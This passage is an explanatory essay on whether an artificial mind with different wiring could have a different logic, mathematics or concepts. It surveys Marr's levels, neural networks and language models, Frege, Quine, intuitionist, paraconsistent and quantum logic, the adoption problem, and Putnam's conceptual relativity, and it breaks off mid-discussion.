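# Would an artificial mind with different wiring have a different logic, mathematics or concepts?

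## What would it mean for a mind to have a different logic, mathematics or concepts?

Every human brain consists of living nerve cells, learns over a single lifetime through one set of senses, and cannot copy its contents into another brain. AI systems run on silicon chips and learn very differently from children. Could these differences give an AI system a different logic, mathematics or basic concepts, such as *object* and *cause*, or would they change only how it reaches the same results? Philosophers long asked this question about imagined beings. Experiments can now help answer it, because researchers can look inside machines that calculate, prove theorems and classify things.

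Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, gives one reason to expect a difference in *An Alien Mind* (2026). AI is "grown more than designed", Pachocki writes, because engineers repeat one simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing power, and nobody designs the complicated system that results. Pachocki argues that since human intelligence arose in a fundamentally different way, nobody can assume that a machine will hold to human principles or extend them to new cases as a person would. This argument is concerned more with values than with logic, and a different origin does not by itself produce a different logic, since calculators from different manufacturers give the same answer to 7 + 5.

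### Architecture, concepts and valid inference

A *cognitive architecture* is the fixed organisation of a mind or machine, which includes its parts, memory, senses and way of learning but not what it has learned. A mind with "different wiring" has a different architecture. In *Cognitive architectures*, Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009) say that an architecture usually includes short-term and long-term memories, the format of their contents, and the processes that use and change those contents. They leave out beliefs and knowledge, which change over time. They compare the architecture to a house's foundation, roof and rooms, as opposed to its furniture, although some houses have built-in shelves. A medieval monk and a modern engineer have the same kind of architecture, even though their beliefs and knowledge are very different.

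A *concept* is a way of grouping things that a thinker can apply to new cases and use in inference. Someone with the concept *bird* can recognise a bird of an unfamiliar species and infer that it probably lays eggs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts "the building blocks of thoughts", and they also matter for memory and learning. Philosophers still disagree about what kind of thing a concept is, but defining concepts by their use lets us ask whether a machine has a given concept without first settling whether it has a mind.

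A *valid inference* is a step from premises to a conclusion that cannot lead from truth to falsehood. *Logical Consequence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this example: if we charge high university fees, only the rich will enrol; we charge high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol. The conclusion may well be false, because the first premise may be false, but anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. By contrast, it is reasonable but not valid to infer that the next swan will be white because every swan so far has been white, since the next one could still be another colour.

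Validity concerns how one statement follows from others, not how people in fact think. Kant wrote that logic teaches how the understanding "ought to proceed", not how it does think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* sets this remark beside Gottlob Frege's classification of logic, with ethics, as a normative science. Frege was writing against psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how minds happen to work. The philosopher Gilbert Harman also separated logic from thinking, arguing that reasoning is a procedure for revising one's beliefs and not a kind of proof (Harman 1984). Suppose you know that Ann is either at the museum or at the concert, and you learn that she is not at the museum. You conclude that she is at the concert. Then a friend calls to tell you that the orchestra cancelled. Your inference is still valid, but you now have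 to give up one of its premises, and logic does not determine which one.

Two minds could revise their beliefs very differently and still agree entirely about what follows from what. Mistakes in reasoning do not show that a mind has a different logic either. People are more likely to judge an argument valid when they like its conclusion. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) counts this well-known tendency as a violation of deductive logic. But a person who makes this mistake and concedes it when a critic points it out shares the critic's standard of validity.

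### Four grades of difference

"A different logic" or "different concepts" can mean anything from ordinary differences to ones we can barely imagine. The literature has no settled names for these possibilities, so the four names below are provisional.

The mildest difference is a *difference of method*, in which two systems reach the same answers by different procedures. To add 7 and 5, a child using fingers starts from seven and puts up five fingers one at a time, counting eight, nine, ten, eleven, twelve. A pupil who adds in decimal columns writes 2 in the units column and carries 1 to the tens. A binary circuit holds 7 as 111 and 5 as 101 and adds the columns from right to left. The right-hand and middle columns each total two, counting the carried 1, so in each the circuit leaves 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column totals three, so the circuit leaves 1 and carries 1, and the result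 is 1100, or eight plus four. An observer who saw only correct answers could not tell the three methods apart, but they produce different mistakes. The child who loses count says eleven or thirteen, the pupil who forgets the carry writes 2, and a circuit with one dead output wire may give 8 or 4.

With a *difference of repertoire*, one system has a concept that the other lacks but could learn. Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), while English has only "blue". An English speaker can learn the distinction quickly. The example only partly fits, because English speakers can already see the difference between light and dark blue. As Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability*, having a word for a distinction is separate from being able to represent it.

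An *untranslatable difference* is a much stronger kind, in which one system has a concept that the other can neither express nor learn. Pierucci and colleagues raise the possibility that language models contain distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. An electronic nose could provide an example. It registers a vapour as the joint response, over time, of an array of gas sensors, and a network might sort those responses into stable groups that match no smell or chemical class people recognise. A patient chemist might still be able to learn the grouping, since failing to learn a concept so far does not show that it is unlearnable.

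A *difference of standard* is a disagreement about which inferences are valid. The clearest case is between classical and intuitionist logicians, who all have ordinary human brains. Classical logicians accept the step from "it is not the case that not-A" to "A". Intuitionists, who tie the truth of a mathematical statement to the possibility of proving it, deny that this step is valid in general, because refuting the denial of a statement does not yet prove the statement. So if an AI system rejected an inference that most people accept, and kept rejecting it after correction, its hardware would be only one possible explanation.

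None of these differences implies the next. A machine might use strange methods for everything and still share every human concept and standard of inference. For example, it could add numbers by an unusual method and still get the correct sums.

### The same function in different materials

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of how different machinery can produce the same result. Using the example of a supermarket cash register, Marr (1982) argued that an information-processing system must be described at three levels: what it computes and why, what representations and procedure it uses, and what physical material it runs on.

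At the top level, the register does addition, and there are reasons why it should. Buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles should change the bill, and buying an item and then returning it should leave the customer's total spending unchanged. Addition meets these conditions, but multiplication does not, since a single free item would bring the whole bill to zero. These facts hold however the numbers are written. The middle level is the choice of numerals and a procedure that suits them, such as adding the smallest digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical material, such as gears, transistors or nerve cells. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's circuits. Marr also mentions a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays unbeatable noughts and crosses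 by a fairly standard procedure.

Fingers, columns and circuits thus differ at Marr's middle and bottom levels but are the same at the top level. Philosophers use the term *multiple realisability* for the general possibility that one kind of mental state or process can exist in physically different systems. Hilary Putnam argued for it in 1967 using the examples of hunger and pain. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs plausibly all have both, though their brains differ too much for hunger to be the same brain state in all three. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, adds the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. He also compares mental states to software, where a "copy" command works on many kinds of computer.

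It is less certain than it once seemed how often nature carries out the same function in different materials. In one experiment, researchers rerouted visual input in ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound, and the animals could see to some extent. Polger reports that sceptics reply that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had taken on some of the anatomy of a visual cortex. If that is typical, a function may constrain the material that carries it out. This would count against the idea that very different materials can freely carry out the same function, and it would give a reason to expect differently made systems to end up somewhat alike.

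Multiple realisability shows only that the same function *can* run on different hardware, not that a differently built mind *would* develop the same functions, because architecture also affects what is easy to learn, remember and notice. Marr's example of numerals illustrates the effect on noticing. Decimal notation makes powers of ten obvious but not powers of two, and binary does the reverse. Roman numerals make multiplication very difficult, and Marr even held them largely responsible for the state of Roman mathematics, which is a lot to attribute to a notation.

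The cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) that human minds are shaped by limited time, computation and communication. A person has well under a million hours of experience to learn from, and so needs strong *inductive biases*, which Griffiths defines as any influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. A machine can learn from the equivalent of many lifetimes of data, and what it has learned can be copied to another machine.

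Limited computation leads people to solve a Rubik's cube differently from a computer. Computer analysis has found that every position can be solved in twenty moves or fewer, but the solutions have little structure and are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest people take around fifty moves, using memorised sequences and intermediate goals, such as finishing one side first, and their method fits in a booklet. Both methods solve the cube, but only the human one uses the concept of a finished side. Similarly, machine play can seem alien to Go experts because they cannot find the goal that a move serves. Differences in method may therefore lead to differences in the repertoire of concepts, but Marr's levels cannot settle whether they lead any further.

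### Neural networks and language models

Most of the evidence comes from artificial neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the total. The numbers from the last layer represent an answer. At first the weights are random and the answers are useless. During training, a program measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The network can learn to add or to recognise cats this way, without anyone writing in a rule for either task.

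This changes what we can know at each of Marr's three levels. Engineers choose the procedure a cash register follows. For a neural network, they choose the training goal and the hardware, but training produces the procedure in between, and researchers have to find it afterwards. *Interpretability* is the study of what a network's internal activity represents and computes.

In this setting, a *representation* is a pattern of activity inside a network that reliably tracks some regularity and plays a reproducible part in what the network does next. Pierucci and colleagues require both conditions because a network's possible internal states can be divided up in endless arbitrary ways, and most of these divisions play no role in the computation.

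A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the steps in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words; one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers. The network's layers then adjust these lists in turn based on the surrounding text, so the list for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, to give answers that human raters prefer and, in *reasoning models*, to write out intermediate steps before answering. Many current models also take in images and sound.

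A model's training goal can affect its answers. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in written text. People who miscount don't usually show this pattern. This suggests that GPT-4 used a different method from people, but gives no reason to think that it had a different concept of number.

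Other failures come from missing knowledge about everyday objects. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which GPT-3.5, an earlier model, had to work out what someone believes about the contents of a mislabelled bag. It often went wrong when the bag was transparent, which looked like an inability to reason about beliefs. But the model had learned about bags only from language, and later researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the text stated that a person can see into a transparent bag.

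That dependence on language limits what we can learn from these systems. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and human concepts are among the most prominent regularities in it, so Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap between a model's representations and human concepts. If a model has the human concept of cause, that may be because any capable learner would arrive at it, or because the model picked it up from several billion pages in which people explain things to each other. We can't tell which from the agreement alone. We can learn more from a difference that persists despite all that exposure to human writing.

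A mind formed without human text would be a stronger test. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton assign language models to an "era of human data" and predict that agents learning mainly from their own experience will succeed them. Physics World reported Silver as saying that giving a machine the knowledge people already have does not really answer the question of how it can learn for itself. The training of reasoning models is already a small step towards such learning, but it starts with a network trained on human text.

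## Could any thinker follow a different logic?

Suppose an agent learned everything from its own experience, as Silver and Sutton expect future AI systems to do. Could it come to reject inferences that people accept, and be right to do so? Nineteenth-century philosophers debated a similar question about other imaginable creatures. Some held that logic is a fact about human minds, so a different mind could have a different logic. Frege thought this view rested on a confusion.

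### Psychologism and Frege's reply

John Stuart Mill was the main influence on both sides of the dispute, partly because his own view was inconsistent. The law of non-contradiction holds that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007), Mill treated this law as a generalisation from experience, especially from noticing in ourselves that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude each other. Elsewhere he explained validity without mentioning minds, saying that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true too.

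The psychological account does not explain why it can't be both raining and not raining. Even if nobody could believe and disbelieve the same thing at once, that would only be a fact about believers. The psychological claim is also doubtful, since people often hold contradictory beliefs without noticing.

The German logician Benno Erdmann argued roughly that we cannot conceive of any logic but our own, that the limits of what we can conceive are limits of our minds, and that logic therefore holds only relative to the human species. He called this "hypothetical necessity", meaning that the laws of logic bind creatures that think as we do, while creatures with other minds might have other laws.

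Frege replied in the preface to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893) by separating what is true from what people take to be true. Even if a psychologist found that everybody accepts a certain inference, it might still lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Frege compared the laws of truth to boundary stones set in eternal ground, which our thinking can wash over but cannot move.

If we met beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours, Erdmann would have to say that their laws hold for them and ours for us. Frege answered that we would have found "a hitherto unknown kind of madness" (quoted in Willert 2024, *Do Logical Aliens Think?*). He allowed that we can suppose such beings exist, but he held that we cannot suppose they are right, or doubt whether they or we are right.

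Frege's interpreters disagree about whether these mad beings think at all. James Conant and David Cerbone read Frege as holding that logic *constitutes* thinking, so that nothing counts as thinking unless it accords with the laws of logic. The beings would then not be thinking. But on this reading it is hard to see how anyone could commit a fallacy, or how logic could tell us how we ought to think, since a rule can only guide people who can break it. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker read Frege as holding only that logic sets the *norms* of thinking. The beings would then be thinkers, but very bad ones, much as someone who ignores every traffic light is still driving.

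Willert proposes a reading in between, on which a thinker may break the basic laws of logic but has to acknowledge their authority. Willert compares this to chess. A player who absent-mindedly moves a knight from g2 to h5, which the rules forbid, is still playing chess if she takes the move back when her opponent objects. Someone who sees nothing wrong with such moves is not playing chess. The reading fits the ordinary case of someone who makes a mistake and then concedes it.

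Willert also argues that nobody who seeks the truth can deny the law of non-contradiction, because to stand by the denial you have to rule out its opposite, and in doing so you rely on the law. But this argument seems to work only against a being that never rules anything out. Some philosophers think that a few special contradictions are true, and they can still rule out all the others.

Conant's own view differs from the one he finds in Frege. Strandberg (2021) explains in *The Logical Alien* that Conant thinks we should answer neither yes nor no when someone asks whether there could be a logical alien. The trouble is that nobody has made clear what we are supposed to imagine, not that we are imagining something impossible. Suppose the alien's judgements contradict ours. Then the alien and we cannot both be right, and we have already used our own logic to describe the disagreement. If they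 don't contradict ours, there is no disagreement, and so far no reason to say that the alien has a different logic.

### Selling wood by the area

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a more concrete example in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. He imagined people who stack timber in piles of any height and charge for the ground that each pile covers. Forty logs might cover two square metres in a tall stack and six when laid flat, which would triple the price. If you spread out a small pile to show the sellers their mistake, they might reply that it is now a lot of wood and so costs more. Wittgenstein wrote that we would presumably conclude that they mean something different by "a lot of wood" and have a different system of payment.

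This makes the sellers much less strange. Estate agents also set prices by floor area and mostly ignore ceiling height. To find out how strange the sellers are, we would have to look at what else they do with wood. If they expect the logs to burn for longer once spread out, they have a false belief, which a winter of burning logs should correct. But if they expect the logs to burn for the same time, they understand quantity and are charging for something else.

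The sellers would have a different standard of reasoning only if they meant what we mean by "more wood", knew that nobody had added a log, expected the wood to burn no longer than before, and still sincerely insisted that there was more of it. It is hard to say what such people would believe. The more detail we add to the example, the more they look like people with a false belief or an unusual pricing system.

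### Quine's translator

W. V. Quine made a general argument of this kind in *Word and Object* (1960). Imagine a linguist translating a completely unfamiliar language without a dictionary. She can observe only what the speakers say, when they say it, and which sentences they accept. Suppose she guesses that *ka* means "not". One drizzly morning, the speakers accept both the sentence she translates as "It is raining" and the same sentence with *ka* in front. She could conclude that they believe a contradiction, or that she was wrong about *ka*, which might mean something like "barely".

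Quine thought that the translator should blame her translation, because beyond a certain point a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker. We do the same in our own language. If you ask a friend whether she is happy and she says "Yes and no", you take her to mean that she is happy in one way and unhappy in another.

On this argument, if *ka* means "not", that is because of how speakers use it, above all because they don't accept a sentence together with its *ka* version. If they regularly accepted both, we would lose our main reason for translating *ka* as "not". So it is hard to see how we could ever have good evidence that a whole people denies the law of non-contradiction. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), Quine applied the same reasoning to logicians, arguing that those who try to deny a law of classical logic change the meaning of the logical words and so only change the subject.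 Donald Davidson later extended this style of argument from logic to whole conceptual schemes.

A translation can also fail when the speaker is making sense and the translator has made no mistake. Quine's example was "Neutrinos lack mass", which nobody could have translated into the English of 1930 because listeners would have had to learn some physics first. (Physicists have since found that neutrinos do have a little mass, but this doesn't affect the point.) An impatient translator can therefore mistake unfamiliar concepts for nonsense.

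Quine's translation argument is also in tension with his earlier work. In 1951 he wrote that "no statement is immune to revision", and his examples included the law of excluded middle, which says that for any statement A, either A or not-A. But if dropping this law merely changes what "or" and "not" mean, it is unclear what has been revised. *Analyticity, Undeniability, and Truth* (2020) reports that the later position struck many readers as backsliding, whereas the philosopher Amanda Bryant argues that the tension is only apparent. One way to reconcile the two positions is to treat the translation argument as a rule of thumb that we should nearly always doubt the translation before we doubt the speaker. This rule is enough for the imaginary tribe of contradictors, but it can't establish in advance that every rival logician has changed the subject.

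### Two steps that some logicians refuse

Intuitionists count a mathematical statement as true only if it can be proved, and they do not accept excluded middle as a general law. A short proof shows what this means in practice. An irrational number, such as √2, cannot be written as a fraction of two whole numbers. The theorem states that there are irrational numbers *a* and *b* for which *a* to the power *b* is rational.

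The classical proof begins with √2 raised to the power √2, written √2^√2. By excluded middle, this number is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, we can take both *a* and *b* to be √2. If it is irrational, we can take *a* to be √2^√2 and *b* to be √2. Then *a* to the power *b* is √2^(√2 × √2), which is √2 squared, or 2. In either case, a suitable pair exists.

Intuitionists object to the step "either rational or irrational". The proof doesn't show which pair works, and they hold that an existence proof must provide an example or a method of finding one. But they accept the theorem itself, which can be proved without that step. Let *a* be √2 and let *b* be log₂9, the power to which we must raise 2 to get 9. Then *a* to the power *b* is the square root of 9, which is 3. And *b* is irrational, because if it were a fraction *p*/*q*, then 2 to the power *p* would equal 9 to the power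 *q*, and an even number would equal an odd one. Intuitionists and classical mathematicians both accept this second proof. They also agree about every calculation in the first one, so they disagree only about one kind of step.

It is less clear that Quine's linguist would refuse to believe that anyone reasons like an intuitionist, because intuitionists don't assert a plain contradiction. They don't claim that excluded middle, "A or not-A", is false of any particular statement either, because that would be inconsistent by their own rules, as Williamson points out in *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*. Suppose "A or not-A" were false. Then A could not be true, because that would make "A or not-A" true. So not-A would be true, but that also makes "A or not-A" true. Both sides therefore agree that excluded middle can't be denied, but only the classical logician concludes that it holds, because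 intuitionists reject the step from "not not-P" to "P".

The disagreement is sharper over general statements. In intuitionist mathematics, one can prove that not everything in a certain range either has a given property or lacks it. Classical mathematicians reject such theorems.

A second dispute concerns what follows from a contradiction. In classical logic, everything does. Suppose a hospital's records state both that Maria is allergic to penicillin and that she is not. From this we can derive that the Moon is made of cheese:

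1. Maria is allergic to penicillin.
2. So either Maria is allergic to penicillin or the Moon is made of cheese. (An "or" statement is true if one of its parts is.)
3. Maria is not allergic to penicillin.
4. So the Moon is made of cheese. (This is the only option left in line 2.)

Intuitionists accept this derivation, but *paraconsistent* logicians do not. Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, the best-known paraconsistent system, allows some sentences to be both true and false. The standard candidate is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which seems to be false if it is true and true if it is false. Suppose it is both. Then "Either the liar sentence is true or the Moon is made of cheese" is true because its first half is true. The denial of the first half is also true. But the second half is only false, so the step from line 3 to line 4 has led from truths to a falsehood. The step is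 still safe for sentences that are only true or only false.

In the Logic of Paradox, "if A then B" amounts to "not-A or B". So logicians who drop the step by accepting this system must also give up *modus ponens* for sentences that are both true and false. *Modus ponens* is the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and A to B.

### Changing the subject, or a real disagreement?

Priest accepts some sentences of the form "p and not p". On Quine's view, this should show that Priest doesn't mean *not* by "not". Williamson, who defends classical logic, finds this unbelievable. He has talked and corresponded with Priest, with the intuitionist Michael Dummett and with Putnam, and has never found a reason to think that they use the logical words in unusual senses. They also accuse classical logicians of mistakes, which would be odd if they were only proposing new meanings. A defender of Quine could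 reply that they mean something unusual by "mistake" as well, but if we keep reinterpreting their words in this way, we will soon have to conclude that they aren't speaking English.

There is also a technical problem with saying that the two sides simply mean different things by "not". Two senses of a word can normally coexist in one language, as the two senses of "bank" do in English, but these two become equivalent. Call the classical word *not-C* and the intuitionist one *not-I*. Both obey the rule that if A leads to a contradiction, we may conclude not-A. Suppose that not-C A is true. Adding A would give a contradiction, so by the rule for not-I, not-I A is true too. The same reasoning works in reverse, so the two words are equivalent, and not-I acquires the classical rule that intuitionists reject. Keeping the two apart requires restricting the rules, and the two sides will disagree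 about which rules to restrict.

Williamson's reply to Quine works best for people who belong to our linguistic community. Priest learned English from other English speakers and presumably uses "not" in everyday conversation as they do, which is good evidence that he means the same by it in a philosophy seminar. We would have no evidence of this kind for a thinker that had never belonged to a human community. Like Quine's linguist, we would have to interpret it from its behaviour alone, and we would have much more reason to suspect a bad translation.

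JC Beall and Greg Restall's *Logical Pluralism* (2006) offers a different way to settle the dispute, by treating "valid" as the unclear word. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true, but "case" can be understood in several ways. If cases are complete possible worlds, we get classical logic. If they are stages in the construction of mathematical knowledge, at which some questions are still open, excluded middle fails. If they are situations that may be inconsistent, a contradiction no longer implies everything. Classical logicians, intuitionists and paraconsistent logicians would then each be right about a different relation between premises and conclusions.

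One objection is that these relations don't seem to be on a par. Suppose you know that an argument's premises are true and that it is classically valid. Then its conclusion is true, and if you want to believe what is true, you have every reason to accept it, even if the argument is not intuitionistically valid. An intuitionist won't be satisfied with being right about a different relation, because she thinks that classical validity doesn't guarantee a true conclusion when the premises are true. Suki Finn raises another objection in an abstract on PhilArchive, arguing that alternative logics must share a basic higher-level logic that includes counterparts of modus ponens and *universal instantiation*, the step from a general statement to one of its instances. This would limit how far pluralism can go.

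### Quantum logic

Putnam argued in *Is Logic Empirical?* (1968) that physics gives us a reason to change our logic. He argued against the distributive law, which lets us go from "p, and either q or r" to "either p and q, or p and r". For example, if it is Monday and the shop is either open or closed, then either it is Monday and the shop is open, or it is Monday and the shop is closed.

Electrons seem to break the distributive law. When physicists measure an electron's spin in any direction, they always find either "up" or "down". Suppose an electron has spin up in the horizontal direction. It seems that its spin in the vertical direction is also either up or down. But in quantum mechanics, no electron has a definite spin in both directions at once, so neither "horizontal up and vertical up" nor "horizontal up and vertical down" is true of this electron. Putnam proposed keeping the physics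 and dropping the distributive law.

The main objection is that quantum logic changes the meaning of "or". We ordinarily take "up or down" to be true only if at least one half is true, but in quantum logic it counts as true when neither is. Quine's charge of changing the subject looks much stronger here than it did against the intuitionists. Williamson still counts committed quantum logicians as real dissenters, because they accuse classical logicians of misusing the ordinary "or". But they then have to explain how an ordinary "or" statement could be true when neither half is.

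According to PhilArchive's summary, Gardner (1971) also objected that Putnam's change of logic does not resolve the paradoxes of quantum theory, and that we can resolve them without changing our logic. Putnam later withdrew the proposal. In *Quantum logic and the question of the empiricality of logic*, Drozdowska (2024) concedes much of the criticism but still thinks that empirical discoveries like those of quantum theory can bear on which logical laws are adequate.

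### Rules that nobody can learn just by being told

Saul Kripke objected to something more basic in Putnam's proposal, the idea that we can "adopt" a logic at all. The objection goes back to a dialogue of 1895 by Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a step from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third line.
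- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, the premise that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C down, but the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. It first wants to add D, the premise that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, Achilles has written down more than a thousand premises, and the Tortoise hasn't accepted Z. It treats each rule of inference as one more thing to believe and never infers anything.

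In 1936, Quine used Carroll's dialogue to argue against the view that logical truths are conventions. A convention is general, so we already need logic to apply it to a particular case. Kripke later turned this argument against Quine's own claim that we can revise logic like any other theory. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) quote Kripke's example of a man who doesn't see that a universal statement implies its instances. He believes that all ravens are black, but he can't conclude that a raven in a dark room is black. Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. The man believes this, but it doesn't help him, because it is itself a universal statement, and he would need the ability he lacks to apply it to "All ravens are black".

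Romina Padró, who now publishes as Birman, called this the *adoption problem*. *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025) sets it out as four claims that cannot all be true: (1) to adopt a rule rationally is to start inferring by it because one has come to accept it; (2) to do this, one must first use the rule as a premise in another inference; (3) for some basic rules, that other inference already requires inferring by the rule; and (4) people can rationally adopt any rule.

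Some philosophers think the new habit need not come from accepting the rule. Michael Devitt and J. R. Roberts compare inference to a skill, which a coach can teach by telling the learner what to infer in one case after another, until the learner can do it alone. Williamson likewise thinks that we can pick up patterns of reasoning by imitation and practice. He imagines a philosopher called Phil who comes to dislike excluded middle and trains himself, by a kind of aversion therapy, to stop relying on it. Defenders of the adoption problem reply that a blow to the head could also change how someone reasons, but that this would not make the change rational. They may be right, but this matters little for whether a differently built mind could have a different logic, because a mind's first habits of inference do not have to come from reasoning.

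Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, argue that Kripke's version of the adoption problem depends on assumptions we can resist. But Fairbank and Hlobil report that Boghossian and Wright still conclude that nobody can rationally adopt certain rules, because we can't state the rules for some logical words without using those words. For example, you couldn't teach someone the word "if" by saying, "If you accept 'if A then B', and you accept A, then accept B."

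Cohnitz and Nicolai think that a reasoner needs surprisingly little to adopt a new logical rule. Suppose someone has never made the step from "This paper is white" to "Something is white". We tell her that if a description is true of a particular thing, then it is true of something. She can apply this to the paper without already having the new rule, because she needs only modus ponens and the ability to put a particular expression into a general pattern. Anyone who speaks a language already has the second ability, since a person who understands "Sam kisses Martin" can also understand "Martin kisses Sam". Moreover, most proposals for a new logic drop a classical rule, and nobody has to acquire a new rule to stop using an old one.

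The adoption problem implies that a mind cannot consist only of stored statements. A computer that holds every axiom of geometry in memory but has no program for applying them will never prove a theorem. A cash register can add without storing any statement of the laws of addition. So any mind that learns rules from statements must already have some dispositions to infer one statement from another, including some form of modus ponens and the ability to apply a general pattern to a particular case.

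These dispositions could be inborn or come from practice or training. They do not have to include all of classical logic. A follower of the Logic of Paradox accepts modus ponens only in a restricted form, and Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that this is enough. An animal that never learns rules from statements might not need these dispositions at all.

### Which differences of standard are coherent?

Disagreements over particular rules are clearly coherent. Intuitionists and paraconsistent logicians can say which steps they reject and why, and they keep enough logic to work out the consequences of their own views. Their opponents can learn to reason as they do, for the sake of argument. Standards have also changed over time. Aristotle and the medieval logicians accepted the inference from "Every F is G" to "Some F is G". Modern logicians reject it because, as there are no unicorns, they count "Every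 unicorn has a horn" as true and "Some unicorn has a horn" as false.

These examples show that the first premise of Erdmann's argument is false, since we can conceive of alternative logics. They also make Frege's talk of madness seem too strong for beings who reject only one or two of our laws. Frege could still insist that when two logics really conflict, at most one is right, and nothing about either thinker's wiring would settle which.

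Conant seems right that "a completely different logic", one that rejects all of ours, does not yet describe anything. If a being accepted every statement together with its denial, we could not learn what it believed from what it accepted, and we could never identify its word for "not". If it could never apply a general statement to a particular case, or draw a conclusion from an "if" statement, it could have many sentences but could not reason from them.

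Cases like the wood sellers and quantum logic fall in between, and our judgment of them depends on how the thinker behaves elsewhere. If a thinker refused an inference we accept, we would first check whether it refused all inferences of the same kind or only this one, which might be a slip. We would also check whether it still refused after we explained our reasons. Then we would look at how it used "not", "or" and "if" in ordinary situations, because if it used them very differently from us, we might have mistranslated it.

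## Can two minds divide the world into different objects and both be right?

Two thinkers could accept the same rules of inference and still disagree about what there is to reason about. If you ask how many things are on a stage, a concertgoer may say one, a piano, while the piano tuner says several thousand. They don't really disagree, because one is counting instruments and the other is counting parts. Putnam (1990), in *Realism with a Human Face*, described a stranger case, in which both sides simply count *objects* and get different numbers.

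### Three objects or seven

The logician Rudolf Carnap would have said that a world containing just three indivisible particles, *a*, *b* and *c*, contains three objects. But some Polish logicians held that any two objects make up a further object, their *sum*. On their theory of parts and wholes, called *mereology*, the same world contains seven objects: *a*, *b*, *c*, *a* + *b*, *a* + *c*, *b* + *c* and *a* + *b* + *c*.

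To pick out a sum, we decide for each particle whether it is in or out. Three such decisions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, but one of them leaves every particle out, so there are seven objects. With ten particles, the Polish logician would count 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 objects. Some logicians also accept a "null object" that is part of everything, so they would count eight objects in the three-particle world.

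We count some scattered things as single objects, such as a chess set or Indonesia. Other sums can sound absurd, and Putnam's invented Professor Antipode thinks it is crazy to say that there is an object consisting of the Eiffel Tower and his nose. Being in several pieces can't be what is wrong with that sum, since the chess set and Indonesia are in several pieces too.

In Putnam's view, neither three nor seven is the uniquely correct answer, because "object" and "exist" have several uses, and nothing about the particles makes one use the right one. This is *conceptual relativity*, the view that some questions, such as how many objects there are, have answers only relative to a choice of concepts. But once we have said how we are using "object", only one answer is correct, and someone who uses the word as Carnap did and counts four is mistaken.

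Putnam objects to the reply that there is only one world, like a sheet of dough, which people cut into different pieces. He asks what the parts of the dough are. If we list all seven, we already agree with the Polish logician, and if we list only *a*, *b* and *c*, we already agree with Carnap.

The two sides can still understand each other. If *a* is red and *b* is black, the Polish logician says, "There is an object that is partly red and partly black", meaning *a* + *b*. Carnap recognises no such object, but he can treat this as another way of saying that there is a red object and there is a black object. A sum can be partly red only if it contains a red particle, so the two sentences are true in the same circumstances. As Marvan (2016) explains in *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics*, the Polish logician counts 2ⁿ − 1 objects wherever Carnap counts *n*. The two sides would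 never make different predictions about any particle, so they differ at most in their repertoire of concepts.

Raatikainen (2001), in *Putnam, Languages and Worlds*, objects that Putnam confuses languages with theories. Professor Antipode could learn the Polish logician's vocabulary, including "is part of", and use it to deny that *a* and *b* have a sum. To get seven objects, you also need the postulate that any two objects have a sum, and this postulate might be false. Raatikainen seems right about the vocabulary. But Putnam could still ask what would *make* the postulate false, since Antipode and the Polish logician agree about the position and colour of every particle.

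Other critics find sums too odd to take seriously. Marvan points out that when a lamp has a detachable shade, the lamp without its shade is an object and so is the lamp with its shade, so there seem to be two lamps in a room where anyone can see only one. A mereologist could perhaps reply that "lamp" applies only to the larger object. Putnam later used an example from physics that is harder to dismiss. Physicists distinguish fermions, such as quarks, from bosons, such as photons. Any number of bosons can share a quantum state, but no two fermions can. Yet in some models, physicists can rewrite a theory that mentions only fermions as an equivalent theory that mentions only bosons.

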